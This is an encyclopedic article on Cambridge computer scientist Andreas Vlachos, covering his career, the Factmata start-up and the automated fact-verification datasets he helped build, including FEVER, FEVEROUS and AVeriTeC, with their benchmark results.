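# Andreas Vlachos: career and work on automated fact verification

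## Who is Andreas Vlachos, and how did he become a professor at Cambridge?

Andreas Vlachos, a Greek computer scientist, is Professor of Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge and a Dinesh Dhamija Fellow of the university's Fitzwilliam College. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that makes computers analyse and produce human language. People outside the field are most likely to know him for his work on fact verification, or automated fact-checking, in which a system receives a claim, such as a politician's statement about unemployment, looks for evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Vlachos helped to define this as a research task in 2014, and he and his colleagues built two of the datasets that researchers use to measure progress on it, FEVER (2018) and AVeriTeC (2023).

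On his homepage, Vlachos lists fact-checking, dialogue modelling and imitation learning as current projects, along with many older interests going back to biomedical text mining. His *team* page lists eight PhD students and three postdoctoral researchers. All three postdocs work on automated fact-checking, while the students' topics include forecasting, group deliberation and AI-assisted reviewing. The team is part of Cambridge's larger NLP group. The staff list on the University of Cambridge's *Natural Language and Information Processing Research Group* page includes "computational journalism" among his interests.

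### Athens and Edinburgh

Vlachos took his first degree in computer science at the University of Athens. The fullest account of his early career is *Checking the facts in an era of fake news* (2017), a profile by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that later supported his doctorate. He found his first student project, on web development and databases, dull, so his supervisor suggested one involving financial sentences and acronyms. Vlachos wrote rules for handling them and then, with a friend, software that applied the rules. This project was his first encounter with artificial intelligence, which by his account nobody taught in Greece at the time.

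In 2003 he went to the University of Edinburgh for a master's degree focused on AI. His thesis, *Active learning with support vector machines* (2004), dealt with the expense of having people label the examples that programs learn from, a problem that recurs in most of his later work.

Suppose a biologist wants a program that picks out sentences about genes. She has 10,000 sentences but is willing to label only 500. If she chooses them at random, much of her effort goes to sentences the program would have classified correctly anyway. In active learning, she labels a small first batch and the program trains on it. The program then scores the remaining sentences and selects those whose classification is least certain. She labels these, the program trains again, and the cycle repeats. A support vector machine suits this procedure because it places a boundary between two classes of examples, with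 as wide a gap on either side as the data allow, and the sentences nearest the boundary are the least certain.

The cycle has no natural end, so someone has to decide when more labels are no longer worth the effort. Vlachos addressed this question in *A stopping criterion for active learning*, a 2008 journal article that grew out of the Edinburgh research. According to Gates Cambridge, it was still his most cited paper in 2017.

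### Gene names in fruit-fly papers

Edinburgh was also his first choice for a PhD, but he could not cover his living costs there. In 2004 he applied instead for a paid research assistant post at Cambridge. The job was in biomedical information extraction, which means taking findings from scientific papers and putting them into databases that other scientists can search.

Much of this work concerned *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, and FlyBase, a database where curators record published findings about fly genes. The first step is to find the gene names, which is hard because fly geneticists have given genes names such as *white* and *hedgehog*. A program that only matches words against a list will often make mistakes, so it has to use the surrounding words to tell whether "white" means the gene or the colour of an eye. Vlachos's publications include a 2006 paper with Caroline Gasperin, Ian Lewin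 and Ted Briscoe on recognising gene names in fly articles and on anaphoric linking, which means working out which gene a later phrase like "this gene" refers to. A 2008 article, co-written with FlyBase curators, concerned using NLP to help curators in their work.

Vlachos began his doctorate at Cambridge in 2006 with a Gates Cambridge Scholarship, as a member of Peterhouse. Briscoe, a computational linguist, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a specialist in machine learning, supervised him. His thesis, *Semi-supervised learning for biomedical information extraction*, is dated 2010. Semi-supervised learning is another way to deal with the shortage of labels. The program learns from a small set of labelled examples and uses patterns in a much larger unlabelled set to learn more than it could from the labelled examples alone.

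Ghahramani's influence shows in Vlachos's papers from those years. Several use Dirichlet process mixture models, a statistical method for sorting items into groups when the number of groups isn't known in advance. Vlachos, Ghahramani and Anna Korhonen applied the method to verbs, to group those that behave similarly. In a 2010 paper, Vlachos combined these models with active learning, his subject at Edinburgh.

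### Three postdoctoral posts and a method

His first postdoctoral job was with Mark Craven in the Department of Biostatistics and Medical Informatics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. His work there shifted from names to events, meaning what a paper says one molecule does to another. Vlachos had already worked on events as a student in the BioNLP 2009 shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same hidden test data.

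To extract the content of the sentence "Protein A blocks the production of protein B," a system has to mark "production" as an event and protein B as the thing produced. It must then mark "blocks" as a second event that acts on the first, with protein A as its cause. These decisions depend on each other, so one mistake can cause others. If the system misses "production", it has nothing to attach "blocks" to.

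A system trained only on perfect sequences of decisions has not learned how to continue after a mistake. Imitation learning, a family of methods with roots in robotics, addresses this problem. In training, an "expert" supplies the best next choice at every step; for text, the expert is usually a procedure that consults the human annotators' correct answers. The learner copies those choices at first, then starts making some of the decisions itself, and the expert supplies the best next choice from wherever the learner has ended up. The training data therefore include the learner's own mistakes and the best way to continue after them. Vlachos and Craven published a system of this type for event extraction in 2011, under the name "search-based structured prediction", and an extended version in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2012. Vlachos also published a comparison of imitation learning algorithms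 in 2012, as sole author.

He then returned to Cambridge for two and a half years to work with Stephen Clark. Since his next move came in 2014, he must have arrived in 2011 or 2012. The project was on spoken dialogue systems, such as those that let tourists ask their phones for directions around a city. Such a system needs semantic parsing to turn "find me a cheap restaurant near the museum" into a formal query that a database can run. It also needs context, because the tourist may next ask "how do I get there?" without naming the place. Vlachos and Clark's 2014 article on this problem introduced a new collection of annotated text. It again used imitation learning, because building a query piece by piece involves a chain of decisions in which early errors can cause more errors later. Jacob Andreas, then a master's student under Vlachos, was the first author of a second paper from this period,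 on semantic parsing as a form of machine translation.

In 2014 Vlachos moved to University College London (UCL) to join Sebastian Riedel's Machine Reading group. He and Riedel devised a fact-checking project with the BBC and published the paper that set out fact-checking as a task for NLP. Judging by Gates Cambridge's account, he changed subject more out of an interest in politics than because of anything in his earlier research. The two subjects are technically closer than they look, though, because a fact-checking system must also extract structured information from text and make a series of interdependent decisions, and labelled examples are again scarce.

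### Sheffield and Factmata

Vlachos's first permanent academic post was a lectureship at the University of Sheffield. His own pages don't include a start date, but the evidence suggests 2015. The bibliographic database CSAuthors lists him at Sheffield from 2015 to 2018, and his team page lists Gerasimos Lampouras as a postdoc working with him on language generation from 2015. Gates Cambridge wrote in July 2017 that he had "recently" moved to Sheffield, which is vague but consistent with 2015.

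At Sheffield he continued to work on imitation learning, using it to generate text as well as analyse it. One project generated weather forecasts from the data on weather sites. In 2016 he took on James Thorne as a PhD student in automated fact-checking. Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal co-supervised the doctorate, which Amazon supported. The four later created FEVER.

Vlachos also co-founded Factmata, a fact-checking start-up, with Dhruv Ghulati, Robert Stojnic and Riedel. Google's Digital News Initiative, a fund for journalism projects, gave it €50,000 in November 2016, according to Nieman Lab's *In Italy, at least, Facebook will let fact-checkers "go hunting" for fake news* (2018). After Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump, newspapers wanted to know whether software could do anything about false news. The New York Times' *In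 Europe's Election Season, Tech Vies to Fight Fake News* (2017), published on 1 May, opened with Vlachos, "a Greek computer scientist living in a northern English town". It reported that Factmata would release an automated fact-checking tool before the British general election of 8 June. It also mentioned that he was an adviser to the Fake News Challenge, a competition that Dean Pomerleau and Delip Rao had started with a $2,000 prize and that had drawn more than 100 teams.

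The tool was to be a Chrome extension that would show a link to the official figure beside any statement about immigration or employment on a web page. Rowland Manthorpe of *Wired UK*, whose report Nieman Lab quotes, met Ghulati before the planned launch and saw only a static mock-up. He pointed out that a release on election day would be too late to affect the vote. The tool seems not to have been released that summer. In mid-July, Gates Cambridge wrote that the company would not launch until it had developed a plug-in, and in February 2018 Nieman Lab still described the product as unlaunched.

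By then Factmata had raised $1 million from investors including the Twitter co-founder Biz Stone, and its business was moving away from fact-checking. The Google News Initiative's *Factmata* page, from about 2018, describes a company of fourteen full-time staff whose main work was scanning millions of web addresses a day to warn advertisers off unsuitable content. The communications firm Cision bought Factmata in November 2022 (Cision, 2023), and the companies did not disclose the terms (Daily Research News Online, *Cision Buys 'Fake News' Monitor Factmata*, 2022). BusinessCloud described the product at the time of the sale as AI that tracks narratives in articles and social media and picks out those that could help or hurt a brand.

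Vlachos may not have been involved in much of this. By July 2017 he had an advisory role, and Ghulati was the chief executive and public face. The biography on Vlachos's homepage doesn't mention the company. He told Gates Cambridge that he had stayed in academia because he felt freer there to raise social questions, such as diversity in machine learning, and could have an effect on students. The episode does show that a checker for a few economic statistics, roughly what researchers could build in 2017, was far from a product that people would pay for.

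### Return to Cambridge and the chair

Vlachos rejoined Cambridge in October 2018, according to *Dr Andreas Vlachos wins an ERC Grant*, the university's announcement of his European Research Council award for the AVeriTeC project. The announcement gives his rank as Senior Lecturer.

He became a professor at Cambridge in 2022 and a full professor in 2025, which may be why accounts of his title differ. In June 2022 the Cambridge University Reporter (2022), the university's official gazette, listed him among 100 people whom the General Board proposed for Grade 11, the lower of Cambridge's two grades of professorship, from 1 October 2022. The University of Cambridge's *Annual Report of the Faculty* for 2021–22 confirms the promotion, and reserves the phrase "full Professorships" for the higher Grade 12. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board* (2025) put him forward for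 a Grade 12 chair from 1 October 2025, one of 27 successful candidates out of 36 across the university, and his department congratulated him the same day.

Andreas Vlachos is Professor of Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge, according to his departmental profile. Another Cambridge page, *Andreas Vlachos*, still has "Associate Professor in Natural Language Processing" in its heading, but its text calls him a professor, so the heading is out of date.

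### Funders and awards

Vlachos lists eleven funders on his homepage. The public ones are the European Research Council, the American defence research agency DARPA, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and two British research councils, the EPSRC for engineering and physical sciences and the ESRC for economic and social research. Four are the technology companies Facebook, Amazon, Google and Huawei. The other two are Cambridge Language Sciences, a research network within the university, and Imminent, a translation company's research centre.

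According to the team page, the European grant pays for all three current postdocs and two of the PhD students. It also paid for Michael Schlichtkrull and Zhijiang Guo, Vlachos's co-authors on the AVeriTeC dataset, when they were on the team. Facebook funded a postdoc on fact-checking, in collaboration with Riedel, from 2020 to 2022. Huawei has supported several doctorates, including Julius Cheng's on machine translation.

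Cheng and Vlachos won the best short paper award at EMNLP 2023, one of the main NLP conferences, for speeding up minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method of choosing translations. The method generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that agrees best with the others. This takes many comparisons, and their version saves time by dropping candidates once they are unlikely to be chosen.

A year later, another paper unrelated to fact-checking won a larger prize. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) received a best long paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which the University of Cambridge calls the field's premier venue, and the department later made it Publication of the Year. Pietro Lesci is one of Vlachos's PhD students. The paper measures how much a language model memorises particular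 passages from its training text, which matters for copyright, among other things. It defines memorisation as the causal effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that passage. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the passage and compare the results, but this is too expensive for a large model. Lesci and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, a technique economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing a place that adopted it with one that did not. In the paper, training on a passage takes the place of the policy. Let A be the model's average score at predicting a set of passages that it trains on at some step, and B its average score on comparable passages that it never sees. The estimate is (A after − A before) − (B after − B before). If the first score rises by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, then 0.3 is general improvement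 at predicting text and the remaining 0.2 is memorisation. The method assumes that both scores would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first set, which is easier to defend for randomly shuffled text than for most economic data. Repeating the calculation at successive points in training gives a "memorisation profile" for that particular model, and it requires only a small sample of passages. Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. They found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and that it depended on the order of the training data and on the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the model. The trends were also stable across model sizes, so a developer could use small models to predict what a large one will memorise.

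## How did he and his colleagues turn fact-checking into a task for machines?

When Vlachos joined UCL in 2014, fact-checking was slow work that journalists did by hand. In *Fact Checking*, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) defined it as a task that NLP researchers could work on, in which a system receives a claim and its context (who made it and when) and assigns the claim a truth value.

One of their examples shows why the context matters and why some claims need a rating between "true" and "false". George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, said that real household disposable income was rising. It had grown in the latest quarter, and in 2012 compared with 2011, but it had fallen over the latest four quarters compared with the four before. Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the claim half true. Vlachos and Riedel therefore adopted a five-point scale from true to false.

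They divided the journalist's work into four stages: picking out the statement to check, turning it into questions, finding the answers in suitable sources, and reaching a verdict from those answers. For Osborne's claim, the questions would include which definition of income he meant and what period he was referring to. NLP already had methods for most of these stages, but writing the questions was a new problem. The AVeriTeC dataset addressed it again nine years later.

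The two men took their data from Channel 4's fact-checking blog and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. They examined 221 checked statements and kept 106, dropping predictions, claims about causes and verdicts that rested on sources not available online. They also left out the journalists' written explanations, because the tone often gave the verdict away and a program could have scored well by detecting sarcasm. One explanation, for example, described a figure as having a "handy effect".

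Vlachos and Riedel expected a classifier to fail if it only learned from labelled statements which words go with which verdict, since a statement about barristers' pay doesn't contain the facts needed to check it. Matching new claims to old fact-checks would only work for claims that had already been checked. Treating Wikipedia as a store of true sentences might settle whether Crimea belonged to Russia until 1954, but not a claim that needs a calculation. They also thought people would trust a verdict only if an analysis came with it.

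### Checking statistics against a database

The 106 examples were too few to train a system for the whole task, so Vlachos and Riedel narrowed it. Their 2015 paper, *Identification and Verification of Simple Claims about Statistical Properties*, dealt only with statements that give a number for a country, such as its population or inflation rate. The system compared each number with the one in Freebase, a public database. For example, if a web page gives Lesotho's population as "nearly 2 million" and Freebase has 2,193,843, the error is 9%.

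Recognising that a sentence is about population is harder than the arithmetic, and they had no labelled sentences to learn from. They used the database in place of labels, a technique called distant supervision. They ran web searches for 16 statistical properties, each across 150 to 175 regions, and downloaded the top 50 results. Whenever a sentence contained a place and a number, they extracted the words linking the two, such as "the population of X is". The system then compared the numbers found with each phrase to the populations in Freebase. If the numbers were close for many countries, the phrase probably expressed population.

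Some phrases matched a statistic only by coincidence. For example, "tourists visited X" appeared with just one country, France, and the figure of 68 million was within 3% of France's population. Vlachos and Riedel therefore multiplied each phrase's average error by c/(c + N), where N is the number of values averaged and c is a setting tuned on the training data. With c = 5, the tourist phrase scores 0.03 × 5/6 = 0.025. A phrase that is off by 10% on average but covers 95 countries scores 0.10 × 5/100 = 0.005, which ranks it ahead of the tourist phrase because lower scores are better.

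The system picked out 7,092 statements as claims about particular properties, such as a country's population. Vlachos and Riedel checked them by hand and found that 60% were claims about the right property. That figure measures how well the system found claims; they did not report how accurate its verdicts were. Precision was 90% for population but 11% for population growth, because many countries have similar growth rates, so a matching number is weak evidence that a statement is about growth. The system also misread "The population of Tajikistan is 90% Muslim". When Vlachos and Riedel tested it as a tool for extracting statistics, its average error was 11% on the 43% of cases where it had a matching phrase, and 49% when it had to guess the rest. But it did find real mistakes, including a web page that gave Bolivia's population as 9 million when the estimate was above 10 million.

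James Thorne, Vlachos's doctoral student at Sheffield, rebuilt the system so that it could handle dates and draw on several tables. As Thorne and Vlachos (2017) report in *An Extensible Framework for Verification of Numerical Claims*, they entered it in a competition run by the British charity Full Fact, with 40 claims chosen by journalists. The system could attempt only 11 of them, and the judges gave it 7.5 points. It did respectably on claims that could be checked by looking up a number, which was also the kind that Factmata hoped to check.

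### FEVER: 185,445 claims from Wikipedia

To check claims about more than numbers, researchers needed a much larger set of claims, each linked to evidence that a program could read. Journalists could not supply enough of them, so in *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people make them up.

The team, which included Christodoulopoulos and Mittal of Amazon, took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators read a sentence and wrote simple claims based on it. They then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, making it more specific or more general, or swapping part of it for something similar or dissimilar. In the guidelines' example, swapping in something similar turns "Barack Obama toured the UK" into "Barack Obama visited France", and negating it gives "Obama has never been to the UK before". Some alterations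 keep a claim true, and others make it false or impossible to check.

In a separate stage, annotators who had not seen the source sentence looked for evidence and chose one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough info. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because the labels describe only what Wikipedia contains. They also told annotators not to use their own knowledge. "Shakira is Canadian" is labelled "not enough info" even if Wikipedia calls her Colombian, since she could hold two citizenships.

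Five people labelled each of 7,506 claims so that the team could measure agreement. The Fleiss kappa was 0.68, which means that agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The annotators did less well at finding evidence. Experts with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, and the ordinary annotators had found 72% of the evidence that the experts found.

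The baseline, the simple system that shows how hard the task is, had three stages:

1. It finds the five Wikipedia pages whose words best match the claim, giving rare words more weight.
2. It picks the five sentences from those pages that best match the claim, by the same kind of word matching.
3. A neural network judges textual entailment: whether the sentences imply the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

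Thorne and colleagues wanted to reward systems that backed their verdicts with evidence. The measure now called the FEVER score is the percentage of claims that a system labels correctly, but a supported or refuted claim counts only if the system also returns at least one complete set of evidence.

Checking the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in America's most populous county takes two sentences of evidence. One, from the page on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County, and the other, from the county's page, calls it the most populous in the country. A system gets a point if it answers "supported" and returns both sentences, even if it adds three irrelevant ones. If it answers "supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots, it gets no point, because its correct verdict may have been a guess.

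On the test set, the baseline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the required evidence. Its main weakness was search, which retrieved complete evidence for only 46% of the claims that needed it. When given the right sentences in a development test, the entailment model chose the correct label 81% of the time. The score with evidence somewhat understated the system's performance, because in about a fifth of the errors that the team examined by hand, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

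The baseline scored slightly lower than a program that answers "not enough info" to every claim. Such a program would score 33.3%, because that label requires no evidence and applies to a third of the test set.

In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), 23 teams competed on a fresh test set, on which the baseline scored 27.45%. The winning team, from the University of North Carolina, scored 64.21%. Its label accuracy, which is measured without regard to evidence, was only four points higher, at 68.21%, so most of its correct verdicts came with proper evidence. The baseline's gap was 21 points.

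### Guessing from the wording

A year later, a group based mainly at MIT found that much of this success might not depend on evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a widely used language model, on FEVER claims with the evidence removed. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

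The cause was how the annotators had written the claims. When people had to make a true sentence false, they often used a negative. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, and "failed to" and "yet to" were equally strong signs that a claim was refuted. Thorne and colleagues had noticed the habit during trials and made the annotation software highlight the word "not" to discourage it, but annotators could still use many other negatives. Vlachos had kept the journalists' explanations out of the 2014 dataset to avoid this kind of shortcut, but here the wording of the claims provided one.

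Background knowledge might also explain the result, since BERT's training data included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a simpler model, with and without word representations learned from other text. The difference was only three points, so they attributed most of the effect to wording.

They then built a test that a model could not pass by judging the wording of the claim alone. FEVER pairs the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with a sentence saying that he joined Plato's Academy there. The researchers paired the opposite claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", with invented evidence that he missed his chance to go. Each piece of evidence supports its own claim and refutes the other, so matching both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs on which a model that ignores the evidence can only score 50%. On the newly written pairs, UNC's entailment model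 fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, and BERT with evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Giving less weight in training to phrases that gave away the answer raised BERT's score by only about three points.

This is a serious objection to treating FEVER results as a measure of reasoning, but it doesn't make the dataset worthless. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) attributes the bias to FEVER's artificial claims, but compares FEVER with two collections of real claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus. A model did better on those collections with the claim alone than with the accompanying text, whereas evidence raised accuracy on FEVER from 61.5% to 88.9%.

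### Harder claims and tables

The FEVER organisers responded by inviting attacks on fact-checking systems. In *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019), "builders" submitted systems, "breakers" wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" tried to correct the weaknesses those claims exposed. The organisers measured a system's resilience as its average FEVER score on the attacks, giving more weight to breakers whose claims were properly written and labelled.

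Every system scored lower on the breakers' claims than on the ordinary test. The most resilient, Papelo, fell from 57.36% to 37.31%, and UNC's fell from 64.21% to 30.47%. Breakers could try their claims on the systems beforehand, so low scores were to be expected, but some of the attacks were very simple. One team changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and the systems averaged 28% on such claims. Another wrote 38 claims about the relative sizes of places, and no system scored a point on them. The only team to enter the fixing round raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%.

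*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) went further towards meeting the criticism. The team, which again included Thorne and Vlachos, collected 87,026 claims whose evidence could be anywhere in a Wikipedia article, including its tables. The claims average 25 words and punctuation marks, compared with nine in FEVER. One names the screenwriter of the western *Red Sundown*, the author whose story it was based on, and that author's pen names. To verify it, a system needs two cells from the film's information box and a sentence from the author's page.

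Aly and colleagues monitored the claims for revealing words while the annotators were still writing. A model that saw only the claims reached 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for always answering "supported". They also required evidence for "not enough info", so a system could no longer score easily by giving that answer to every claim. They changed the rule for cases like Shakira's, so that a claim is now labelled "refuted" if a reader who saw the evidence would feel misled by the claim.

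The baseline got both the verdict and the evidence right for 18% of claims. It retrieved complete evidence for only 29%, so search was again the main limit. Another weakness is in the new dataset itself, where only 5% of claims are labelled "not enough info". The baseline was poor at recognising these claims even when given the correct evidence.

The claims in FEVEROUS were still artificial. Aly and colleagues acknowledged that they were much simpler than real-world claims and didn't cover cherry-picking, the use of true facts out of context to give a false impression. Osborne's claim about incomes, from the 2014 paper, was closer to cherry-picking than anything in FEVER or FEVEROUS.

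### ProoFVer: a verdict with a proof

Vlachos and Riedel argued in 2014 that a verdict needs an analysis. Returning the evidence only partly meets that need, because readers can see which sentences the system found but not how it got from them to its answer. In *ProoFVer* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos had the system write out those steps.

The steps use natural logic, a way of reasoning with ordinary sentences without translating them into formulas. ProoFVer goes through the claim from left to right, replaces each phrase with a matching phrase from the evidence, and names the relation between the two. It uses six relations, including equivalence (same meaning), forward entailment (the evidence phrase implies the claim phrase) and alternation (the two cannot both be true).

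| Claim | Decisive replacement | Relation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain book is a short story | "short story" → "novel" | Alternation | Refuted |
| Southampton F.C. is a soccer team | "soccer team" → "professional association football club" | Forward entailment | Supported |
| Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually | "feeds" → "attracting" | Independence (unrelated) | Not enough info |

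A small fixed set of rules turns the sequence of relations into a verdict, which starts as "supported". In the example of the book, the title matches, so the verdict doesn't change. The mismatch between "novel" and "short story" then changes it to "refuted", and it stays that way because the rest of the claim matches. Nothing else affects the verdict. Krishna and colleagues call such an explanation faithful because it contains the information that decided the verdict. However, a neural network still chooses the phrases and relations, and the proof doesn't explain those choices.

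The system's proofs make its mistakes easy to locate. For example, it labelled the claim "Psych is neither a drama nor comedy" as supported, although Wikipedia describes the series as a comedy drama. The proof contains two negations, for "neither" and "nor", which cancel out under the system's rules.

FEVER had no proofs to train on, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically for its roughly 145,000 training claims. FEVER's annotators had made claims by altering sentences in six ways inspired by natural logic, and the team had a record of which alteration produced each claim. This helped because a proof more or less reverses the alteration. Without the record, accuracy on the development set fell from about 80% to 58%, though a classifier trained on about two fifths of the records could fill in most of what was missing. Claims that weren't made by altering a sentence would have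 no such record.

With its better search component, ProoFVer reached 79.47% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 76.82%. Its label accuracy was the highest on the public leaderboard at the time, 0.3 points above the system whose search component it had borrowed, so writing proofs had not made it less accurate. On a version of Schuster's symmetric test, without further training, it scored 81.7% and the next best system 68.5%, so it relied much less on give-away phrases.

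Krishna and colleagues also asked 15 researchers and data scientists to predict the system's verdicts. They were right 82% of the time when they saw the proofs, with plain English in place of the logical symbols, and 69% of the time when they saw only the retrieved evidence. The proofs made hardly any difference when the verdict was "not enough info", because people tended to fill the gaps from their own knowledge.

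Later systems needed far fewer examples. *QA-NatVer* (2023) assigns the relations by asking a language model questions, and *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this approach used just 32 training proofs.

### FEVER in 2026

These scores are now dated. In November 2026, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reported 80.0% label accuracy on FEVER for a small open model. ProoFVer had achieved about the same with specialised training, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the newer test used evidence collections selected with the help of the annotations. The same model scored 67 to 69% on the adversarial claims of FEVER 2.0.

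Researchers still use the datasets to study particular weaknesses. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) used 4,000 FEVEROUS claims to examine how the length of the text and the position of the evidence in it affect a language model's verdict. A new worry is that large models may have memorised the answers in training, and the study used the development set to reduce that risk. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) credits FEVER with establishing the standard sequence of steps for verifying claims. It also argues that FEVER and the datasets that followed all assume clean and complete evidence, so a good score on them is a poor guide to how a system will perform when the evidence is damaged or partly missing.

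## What did the AVeriTeC project change, and how well can machines check real claims?

With the AVeriTeC project, Vlachos turned from FEVER's artificial claims to real claims by politicians and social media users. The European Research Council funds the project through a Consolidator Grant from its 2019 call, in which 12% of applications succeeded, according to the University of Cambridge. The €1,982,824 grant began in 2020, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Automated Verification of Textual Claims*, a copy of the EU's project data. Papers from 2026 still credit the grant.

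The project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, follows the stages that Vlachos and Riedel set out in 2014, moving from questions to answers to a verdict. The questions and answers also serve as the explanation for the verdict, and readers can use them even if the verdict is wrong.

The project's own example is the claim that "the United Kingdom has ten times Italy's number of immigrants". A claim like "UK has 3.2 million EU immigrants" takes one look-up, but this one takes two figures and a calculation. With the figures for 2016 that appear in the slides of Vlachos, in *Fact-checking as a conversation*, a system could proceed like this:

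1. How many immigrants did the UK have? 5.64 million.
2. How many did Italy have? 5.03 million.
3. How many times larger is the British figure? 5.64 ÷ 5.03 = 1.12.

The verdict is "refuted", since the UK would have needed about 50 million immigrants for the claim to be true. Using another year wouldn't make the claim true, because the two countries were even closer in 2014 and 2015.

### A dataset of real claims

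Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) assembled *AVERITEC*, a set of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated, to train and test systems of this kind. They started from 8,000 articles found through Google's search tool for fact-checks. They discarded duplicates and dead links, then predictions, opinions and claims that depended on pictures or video.

Workers for the data company Appen annotated the claims in stages, and nobody saw the same claim twice. The first person extracted the claim from the article and added any missing context, since nobody can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without knowing who "we" are. A second person turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third person, who saw the questions and answers but not the article, also chose a verdict and wrote a short justification.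 The two verdicts differed for about 27% of the claims, and new annotators repeated the second and third steps for those. If the verdicts still differed, the team dropped the claim.

AVeriTeC's four possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last, which FEVER and FEVEROUS lacked, covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. For example, the annotators gave this verdict to an American politician's claim in November 2020 that the country had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions did fall from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. George Osborne's claim about incomes, from the 2014 paper, would probably get the same verdict.

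A second set of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims. Their agreement on the verdicts was 0.619, measured by a version of kappa that suits datasets in which one label dominates. Here that label is "refuted", which applies to 62% of the test claims because journalists tend to investigate statements they suspect are false. Fleiss' kappa, which the FEVER team used, was 0.503, compared with 0.68 for FEVER. People therefore agreed less about real claims, though they also had four labels instead of three and the whole web to search.

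### Evidence from the future

Max Glockner and colleagues had argued in 2022 that existing datasets of real claims were unrealistic. Some paired a claim with evidence published later, such as a page from March for a claim made in January. A system could then score well by finding later reports about the claim, but someone checking the claim on the day it was made wouldn't have those reports.

Schlichtkrull and Guo's annotators could only search for pages published before the claim and could not cite the fact-check itself. The team also put the newest claims in the test set, so that a language model trained on older text could not have memorised the answers. This no longer works for current models, because their training data run well past December 2021, the date of the last test claim.

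The date limit is approximate as well. Google estimates when a page appeared and is sometimes wrong. If the annotators couldn't date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days after the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

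The dataset keeps out most late evidence, but the annotators wrote its reference questions after reading the finished fact-check, so they knew what to ask. The team examined 20 examples by hand. Google searches for the claim and for questions written by a model found useful evidence for only nine of them. Searches using the annotators' questions would have found the right evidence for 16.

Glockner and colleagues also raised a harder objection, which is that checkers can refute some claims only if they know why the speaker believes them. For instance, nobody publishes evidence that COVID-19 vaccines don't kill sharks, but a checker can examine the reasoning behind the claim that they do, which is that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. The AVeriTeC dataset names the person who made each claim, so a system can look for that person's reasons, but it may not find them.

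### No credit without evidence

As in FEVER, a correct verdict counts only if the evidence is good enough. But on the open web, the same fact may appear on hundreds of pages in different words, so the AVeriTeC score originally used METEOR, which measures how similar two texts are in wording.

The scoring program matches the system's questions and answers with the annotators' to maximize their total similarity, then divides that total by the number of reference pairs. Suppose there are three reference pairs and the matches score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, above the pass mark of 0.25, so a correct verdict earns credit. If the matches score 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.2, and the system gets no credit even if its verdict is right.

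This method's weakness was clear from the start. When the team compared the two sets of human annotations for the same 100 claims, the average similarity was 0.22, below the pass mark. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator asked where the country ranked in Africa and another asked how much the average person drank. Both questions were reasonable, but they share few words.

The team's baseline scored 15%. When given the annotators' own questions and answers, it got 49% of the verdicts right, so it was weak at judging evidence as well as finding it. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, without web access, scored 10%. For example, it correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens as supported, but invented a statement by the US Department of Agriculture as evidence.

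### The 2024 contest and a new measure

Twenty-one teams entered the first AVeriTeC shared task, as Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Teams could use any model. The organisers added 1,215 newer test claims and supplied an average of 955 documents per claim, so that teams didn't have to pay for web searches. TUDA_MAI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, won with a score of 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. It scored much higher on refuted claims (73%) than on claims with conflicting evidence (19%) or too little evidence (12%).

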